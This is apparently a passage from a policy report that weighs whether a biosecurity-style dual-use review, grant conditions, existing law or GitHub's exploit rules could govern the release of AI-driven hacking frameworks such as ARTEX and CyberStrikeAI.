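OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but others replicated it after six, so the last three months of withholding gained little. A reviewer can decide how long to withhold a framework but can only guess how long replication will take. That time will vary with the framework, and the FortiGate case suggests it can be as short as two months for an attacker content with a rough substitute.

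Delaying a framework's release only postpones attacks unless owners use the time to secure their networks. Suppose a framework would let attackers into 1,000 badly secured networks, and a warning campaign persuades 50 owners a month to fix the problem. A six-month delay then permanently protects 300 networks. Without the campaign, most of the 1,000 would still be open when the framework came out.

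Most of the repairs that matter are ordinary. AWS advises firewall owners to take their login pages off the public internet, replace reused passwords and require a second login check. It also recommends prompt patching more generally. TrendAI says that attackers with AI are still "looking for unlocked doors" but can try thousands of them at once. The FortiGate attacker's own notes described one victim's main systems as "well-protected", which is good evidence that these measures work. Owners could start today, because none of this requires advance knowledge of a particular framework. A planned release date adds a deadline, and perhaps a reason for managers to pay for work they have put off.

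Companies that used a delay to study how the framework behaves would also be better prepared for renamed copies. The Hacker News reports that lists of ARTEX's known addresses go out of date almost as soon as companies publish them, because every copy can run from a new address, but that its agents' behaviour inside a network varies less between copies.

Few people ran CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX in the weeks after their release. Defenders could have used that time to test their own networks with the same software, but most had no reason to know it existed. A private release to South Korean banks in the summer might have exposed some of the weaknesses that attackers looked for in September. Many banks would sensibly refuse to run attack software from a pseudonymous stranger, though, so such a developer would need a national cybersecurity agency or a known security company to test the framework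 and pass it on.

If a competent programmer could rebuild the framework in two months, a reviewer who withholds it for a year mostly keeps it from defenders who would have waited for the official release.

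## Whether the biosecurity procedure could be applied to this software

A review can delay a framework's release only if the person releasing it has to submit it. The US policy of July 2026 covers life-science research, so it doesn't require anyone to submit an exploitation framework. If the government copied the procedure for computing research, with dangerous frameworks in place of dangerous pathogens, it would work fairly well for a university with a federal grant, poorly for a company, and not at all for a pseudonymous developer like the one who wrote ARTEX.

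### Three releases under the same procedure

If an American university group wanted a federal grant to build a reinforcement-learning agent like AutoPentest-DRL, the lead researcher would first have to state in writing whether the agent might turn out to be dangerous, and a university official would certify the application. If the answer was yes or maybe, a university committee would help the researcher assess the risks and benefits, and a national board would then advise the funding agency. The board could ask for a different design, restricted access to the code, or a warning to the journal. The U.S. Government policy lets an agency treat one researcher's violation as the employer's, so the whole university could lose its funding in that field for up to five years because of a false answer.

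Under the biosecurity procedure, reviewers assess a proposal, but nobody can measure what an agent does until it is built. A software version would therefore need a second check shortly before release, which a funder could make a condition of the grant. Similar projects without federal money would need only a yearly report, so their code could be public long before the government heard of them.

A company that pays for its own open-source framework would count as a research institution under the policy, whose definition includes corporations and one-person businesses, but it would have duties only if it received federal research money. A company without that money might still volunteer if it sells to the government, because a refusal can count against it in federal contracting as well as in grants. ThreatBook, which is based in China, would have had little reason to volunteer.

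A company that did volunteer would have trouble finding committee members without a conflict of interest, since its staff benefit from the product. The board might also give advice that suits the company too well, such as offering a hosted service instead of open code, which is roughly what ThreatBook did when it replaced CyberStrikeAI with a paid product.

ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, has no known employer to certify the author's answers and no known grant to withdraw. A new law could impose the duty on individuals, but the government would have to identify Autumn-27 and enforce the law abroad. A free, confidential advice service might work better than compulsion. According to Cox, Autumn-27 wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", and a developer who means that might have used such a service before releasing anything.

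| Step | University with a federal grant | Company paying for its own work | Unaffiliated developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Lead researcher and a university official | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who reviews | University committee, then the national board | The company's own staff, if it volunteers | Nobody |
| What they compare | Expected benefits and harms of the proposal | The same, with sales at stake | Nothing |
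| What they can require | Design changes, restricted access, notice to journals | Whatever the managers accept | Nothing |
| Sanction | Loss of funding for up to five years | Possible loss of federal contracts | None |

The board would therefore have the most power over academic reinforcement-learning agents, which have not been used in any publicly documented attack, and no power over ARTEX, which has been used in many. Supporters could fairly answer that universities also build language-model agents, and that their papers may help people like the FortiGate attacker build more. Covering universities would still have some effect, but it would not reach the most widely installed framework.

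### Where to draw the line

A rule about "reinforcement learning" would cover DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL but miss most of the frameworks that attackers used in 2026. Extending the rule to any agent whose language model was trained by reinforcement learning would make it much too broad. AI companies now train most leading models partly that way, so the rule would include ordinary office assistants. It would still miss PentestChain, which relies on a handwritten table.

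A rule about "software that launches exploits" would instead cover too much, including Metasploit and many of the programs that companies use to confirm that a repair has worked. GitHub met this objection in 2021 when it proposed new wording on harmful code. Jason Lang, a security professional quoted in SecurityWeek, warned that one person might apply the wording to a single demonstration exploit and another to "the whole metasploit framework". The workload would also be too heavy. Metasploit gained 139 modules in 2025, so if each one needed a 90-day review, about 34 would be under review at any time.

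Limiting the rule to automated exploitation frameworks would exclude Metasploit on its own, but it would also exclude general programming agents, which can write a letter or attack a bank depending on their instructions. CrowdStrike said the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks had used one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside ARTEX. A rule broad enough to include Claude Code would also cover much of the software industry.

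Any dual-use rule leaves some cases unclear, including in biology, but the old DURC policy kept most microbiology out of review by combining a short list with a threshold of harm. A software rule could take the same approach if people could agree on the threshold.

### A list of techniques or a test of uplift

A list of techniques is easy to apply, because a developer can see in five minutes whether a program writes its own exploits or searches the internet for victims. But lists go out of date. The White House science office must review the biology policy at least every four years, and a list of hacking techniques from late 2022 would predate almost all language-model agents. Developers can also avoid meeting a list's criteria, for example by leaving out the victim search and letting users add it.

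De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues for controlling only specific abilities that testers have demonstrated in a model, such as consistently producing working exploits for critical flaws. De Gregorio also criticises using computing power as a stand-in for danger, because it can catch harmless models and miss efficient dangerous ones. Controlling demonstrated abilities is better than using a list, but it measures ability, and a very able program adds little if an equally able one is already freely available.

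Uplift, or how much a tool adds to what its users could already do, is the better test, but applying it takes more evidence. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a tool that automates hacking "even for people with minimal computer skills". Italy's cybersecurity agency made a similar point about this whole class of agents in a warning quoted by The Hacker News. A board could check such claims only by running a controlled trial with beginners.

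It would also have to separate the framework's contribution from the model's. Happe and colleagues recommend that authors name the exact models they used and test on at least two. A board could go one step further and run a public framework on the same models. If S(F, m) is the success rate of the new framework F with model m, and S(B, m) is the rate of the best public framework B with that model, then

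what the framework adds = S(F, m) − S(B, m)

In a hypothetical example, a new framework breaks into 10 of 100 test machines and an existing public framework breaks into 6, so the new one adds 4. A year later, both run on a stronger model and break into 60 and 58. The new framework now breaks into six times as many machines as before, but it adds only 2 to the public framework's total, so withholding it would achieve less. If the public framework had broken into only 30, the new one would add 30, and the case for withholding it would be far stronger.

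A board could then reserve trials with people for the few frameworks with a large gap. A practical procedure would use a short list to decide who answers questions, and then use measured uplift to decide what happens to the release. The board would have to publish its threshold in advance, or developers would face the same guesswork that biologists complain about.

### Deadlines and replaced models

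Happe and colleagues date two recent jumps in hacking ability to around November 2025 and April 2026, about five months apart. A 90-day review would take up more than half of such an interval, and its results could be out of date soon after the board reported them. But three months is a short delay given the harm a framework can do. CyberStrikeAI came out on 8 November 2025, and a 90-day review starting that day would have ended on 6 February 2026, when the FortiGate campaign had less than two weeks left to run. The attacker had other tools, however, so the delay might have made no difference.

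The number of versions is a worse problem than the length of the review. ReversingLabs counted 184 versions of ARTEX, and no board could approve each one. Reviewers would have to ignore routine updates and review the software again only when a developer adds a major function, such as the ability to write new exploits.

A review also has to account for changes the developer doesn't make, such as a user connecting a stronger model. The biology policy tells researchers to halt their work if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. This is sensible in a laboratory, where the researcher can stop the experiment. The developer of a public framework can't stop people from using it, so only a hosted service could be paused and tested again.

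A decision to release code is therefore permanent, so the board should first test the framework with the strongest model it can get, including models that companies offer only to vetted customers. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a test on a restricted model would give a rough idea of what anyone could do with the framework about half a year later. The board would be guessing about anything after that, and it should say so in its decision.

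### Who could judge a framework

The biology board draws on more than a dozen fields, and only one of them is cybersecurity. A software board would need people who write exploits, people who defend hospitals and small firms, and people who know how to run a trial. Most of these people work for companies that sell security products or publish agents. Rapid7's staff know as much as anyone about public exploits, but Rapid7 also sells Metasploit Pro. If a software board excluded everyone with a conflict of interest, as the biology policy requires, it would lose much of the expertise. It could instead make members stand aside in particular cases, and it could name them, as the biology board must.

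Government agencies raise a different conflict of interest. Under the biology policy, law-enforcement, intelligence and defence agencies can share information with the board. Some of these agencies also break into computers, as the leak of the National Security Agency's hacking tools showed. Researchers might reasonably suspect that an agency would recommend withholding a good framework from publication and then keep it for its own use. The agencies could send the board information without receiving the code, which would remove most of the temptation to do this.

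The policy has no appeal procedure for an applicant who disagrees with the board. This matters more for software because an author barred from publishing has no alternative, whereas a biologist who loses a grant can look for a private funder. A fair procedure would give written reasons and let different reviewers hear the appeal. The biology board must publicly report its recommendations each year, and a software board could do the same without describing how any framework works.

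### What existing law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the law most likely to cover these releases. Happe and colleagues explain that it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product goes on the market. A university could therefore build an offensive agent without meeting the act's requirements. But it is still uncertain whether publishing the agent under an open-source licence would count as putting it into service. If it did, the act could apply if regulators classified the agent as high-risk.

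De Gregorio notes that the act applies whenever a developer makes a model available in the EU, wherever the developer lives. It exempts many free and open-source models, though it's unclear which ones. If "open-source" requires publishing the training data, most open-weight models lose the exemption, but if publishing the weights is enough, some risky models would avoid scrutiny. The heaviest duties fall on makers of large general-purpose models anyway, while most framework authors only connect their software to somebody else's model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI likewise applies to companies that train very large models.

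Export controls cover intrusion software in the EU and elsewhere, but they generally exempt software that is already in the public domain. A developer may therefore need a licence to sell a framework abroad but not to release it publicly, which is the step a publication review would need to cover. Criminal law can also apply to developers. In Britain it is an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used for a crime, but the law doesn't require a review before release.

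A compulsory review in the United States would also face a free-speech challenge. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a researcher to get a licence before publishing encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that defeated DVD copy protection, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas in it. A rule limited to working attack software would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than a broader rule, especially one that also restricted papers. A grant condition is easier to defend than either, since a researcher can decline the money.

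### GitHub's rules on exploit code

GitHub's present rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when it removed a demonstration exploit for flaws in Exchange, an email server made by its owner, Microsoft. Security researchers objected, and in April GitHub asked for comments on new wording. GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) distinguished "actively harmful content", which it forbade, from "at-rest code" that supports research. GitHub had revised the wording again by June, and *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) clarified that dual-use projects were welcome and that users could appeal.

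Under its current rules, GitHub assumes that people who post exploits mean well. In rare cases of "very widespread abuse", it may restrict a dual-use project to disrupt an attack that is using its site to deliver exploits or malware. It usually does this by making visitors log in, and the restriction is temporary where possible. GitHub removes a project only as a last resort, and says it does not aim to purge the project or copies of it for good. It recommends that authors describe the danger in a disclaimer and give a contact for complaints, but requires neither.

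These rules fit ARTEX badly. An attacker who downloads it once and runs it on a private server is no longer using GitHub to deliver anything, so even heavy misuse might not meet the test. This may partly explain why several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November, as Cox reported. GitHub could tighten the rule, for example by requiring a login to download a framework that several national agencies have linked to attacks. A login would slow down few criminals, but it would record who downloaded the framework and take legitimate users about a minute.

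### Four possible reviewers

| Reviewer | When it can act | Whom it reaches | Strongest measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the work starts, and before release if the grant says so | Grant holders | Stopping the money | No power over anyone else |
| University | Throughout the project | Its staff and students | Refusing approval | Colleagues judging colleagues |
| Conference | After the work is finished | Authors who submit papers | Rejecting the paper | Authors can release the code anyway |
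| Code-hosting platform | After the upload | Its users in any country | Removing the project | Copies elsewhere |

Universities are closest to the work, but their existing ethics boards rarely see it. Happe and Cito judged that ethics review did not apply to 44 of their 54 papers, because the experiments involved no human participants or outside systems. Of the other ten, nine did not mention a review and one mentioned a screening. A university would need a new committee. Few universities have five people who can judge an offensive agent and didn't help to build it, but several universities could share a committee.

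Conferences have reviewers who could apply the procedure, but their rules don't cover authors who never submit. Happe and Cito found that 68% of the papers they had collected only as preprints released code or attack prompts, compared with 40% of the papers in the publication database. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but if it is real, the authors outside the conferences' reach are also more likely to release code or prompts.

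Of the four, only a platform could have acted on ARTEX. Its staff can count downloads and read complaints but can't run a trial on every upload, so platforms are better suited to responding to documented abuse than to predicting it. People would also worry about the owner's interests, because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has removed exploit code for Microsoft's own Exchange software.

Funders are the best place to start. They can act before anyone builds the agent and again before its release, pay for the tests, and already lawfully enforce their terms. They could also share a single board, as the biology agencies must, so that a small agency wouldn't need its own experts.

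### The narrowest rule that could work

A condition on public grants for building hacking agents would meet most of these objections if it applied only to agents that can exploit flaws nobody has patched or sabotage physical systems such as power grids. It would exempt individual exploits, Metasploit modules, frameworks that only choose among public modules, and ordinary defensive tools.

Researchers would answer a short list of questions when applying for the grant and again before releasing the code. If an answer raised concern, the funder would pay for a comparison with the best public framework, using the strongest models available. Because the application would identify such projects early, the funder could prepare the comparison while the researchers were still working. The board would then have 30 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the researchers could publish.

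If the agent exceeded the published threshold, the board could ask for a delay with a named recipient and an end date, or for a hosted version instead of the code. It could not block the paper, and it could keep the code private indefinitely only in an extreme case, such as the model Happe and colleagues describe that sabotages infrastructure. Researchers would get written reasons and an appeal, and would lose money only for giving false answers or breaking the agreed terms.

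This rule would probably apply to a handful of projects a year. It would have exempted DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL, and it would not have covered CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX, because neither is known to have had a public grant. The government could invite other developers to use the same board voluntarily. De Gregorio suggests protecting developers from liability if they test and document their models responsibly, and a similar offer might attract companies that worry about lawsuits. It would appeal much less to someone like Autumn-27, who would have to give up a pseudonym to claim the protection.
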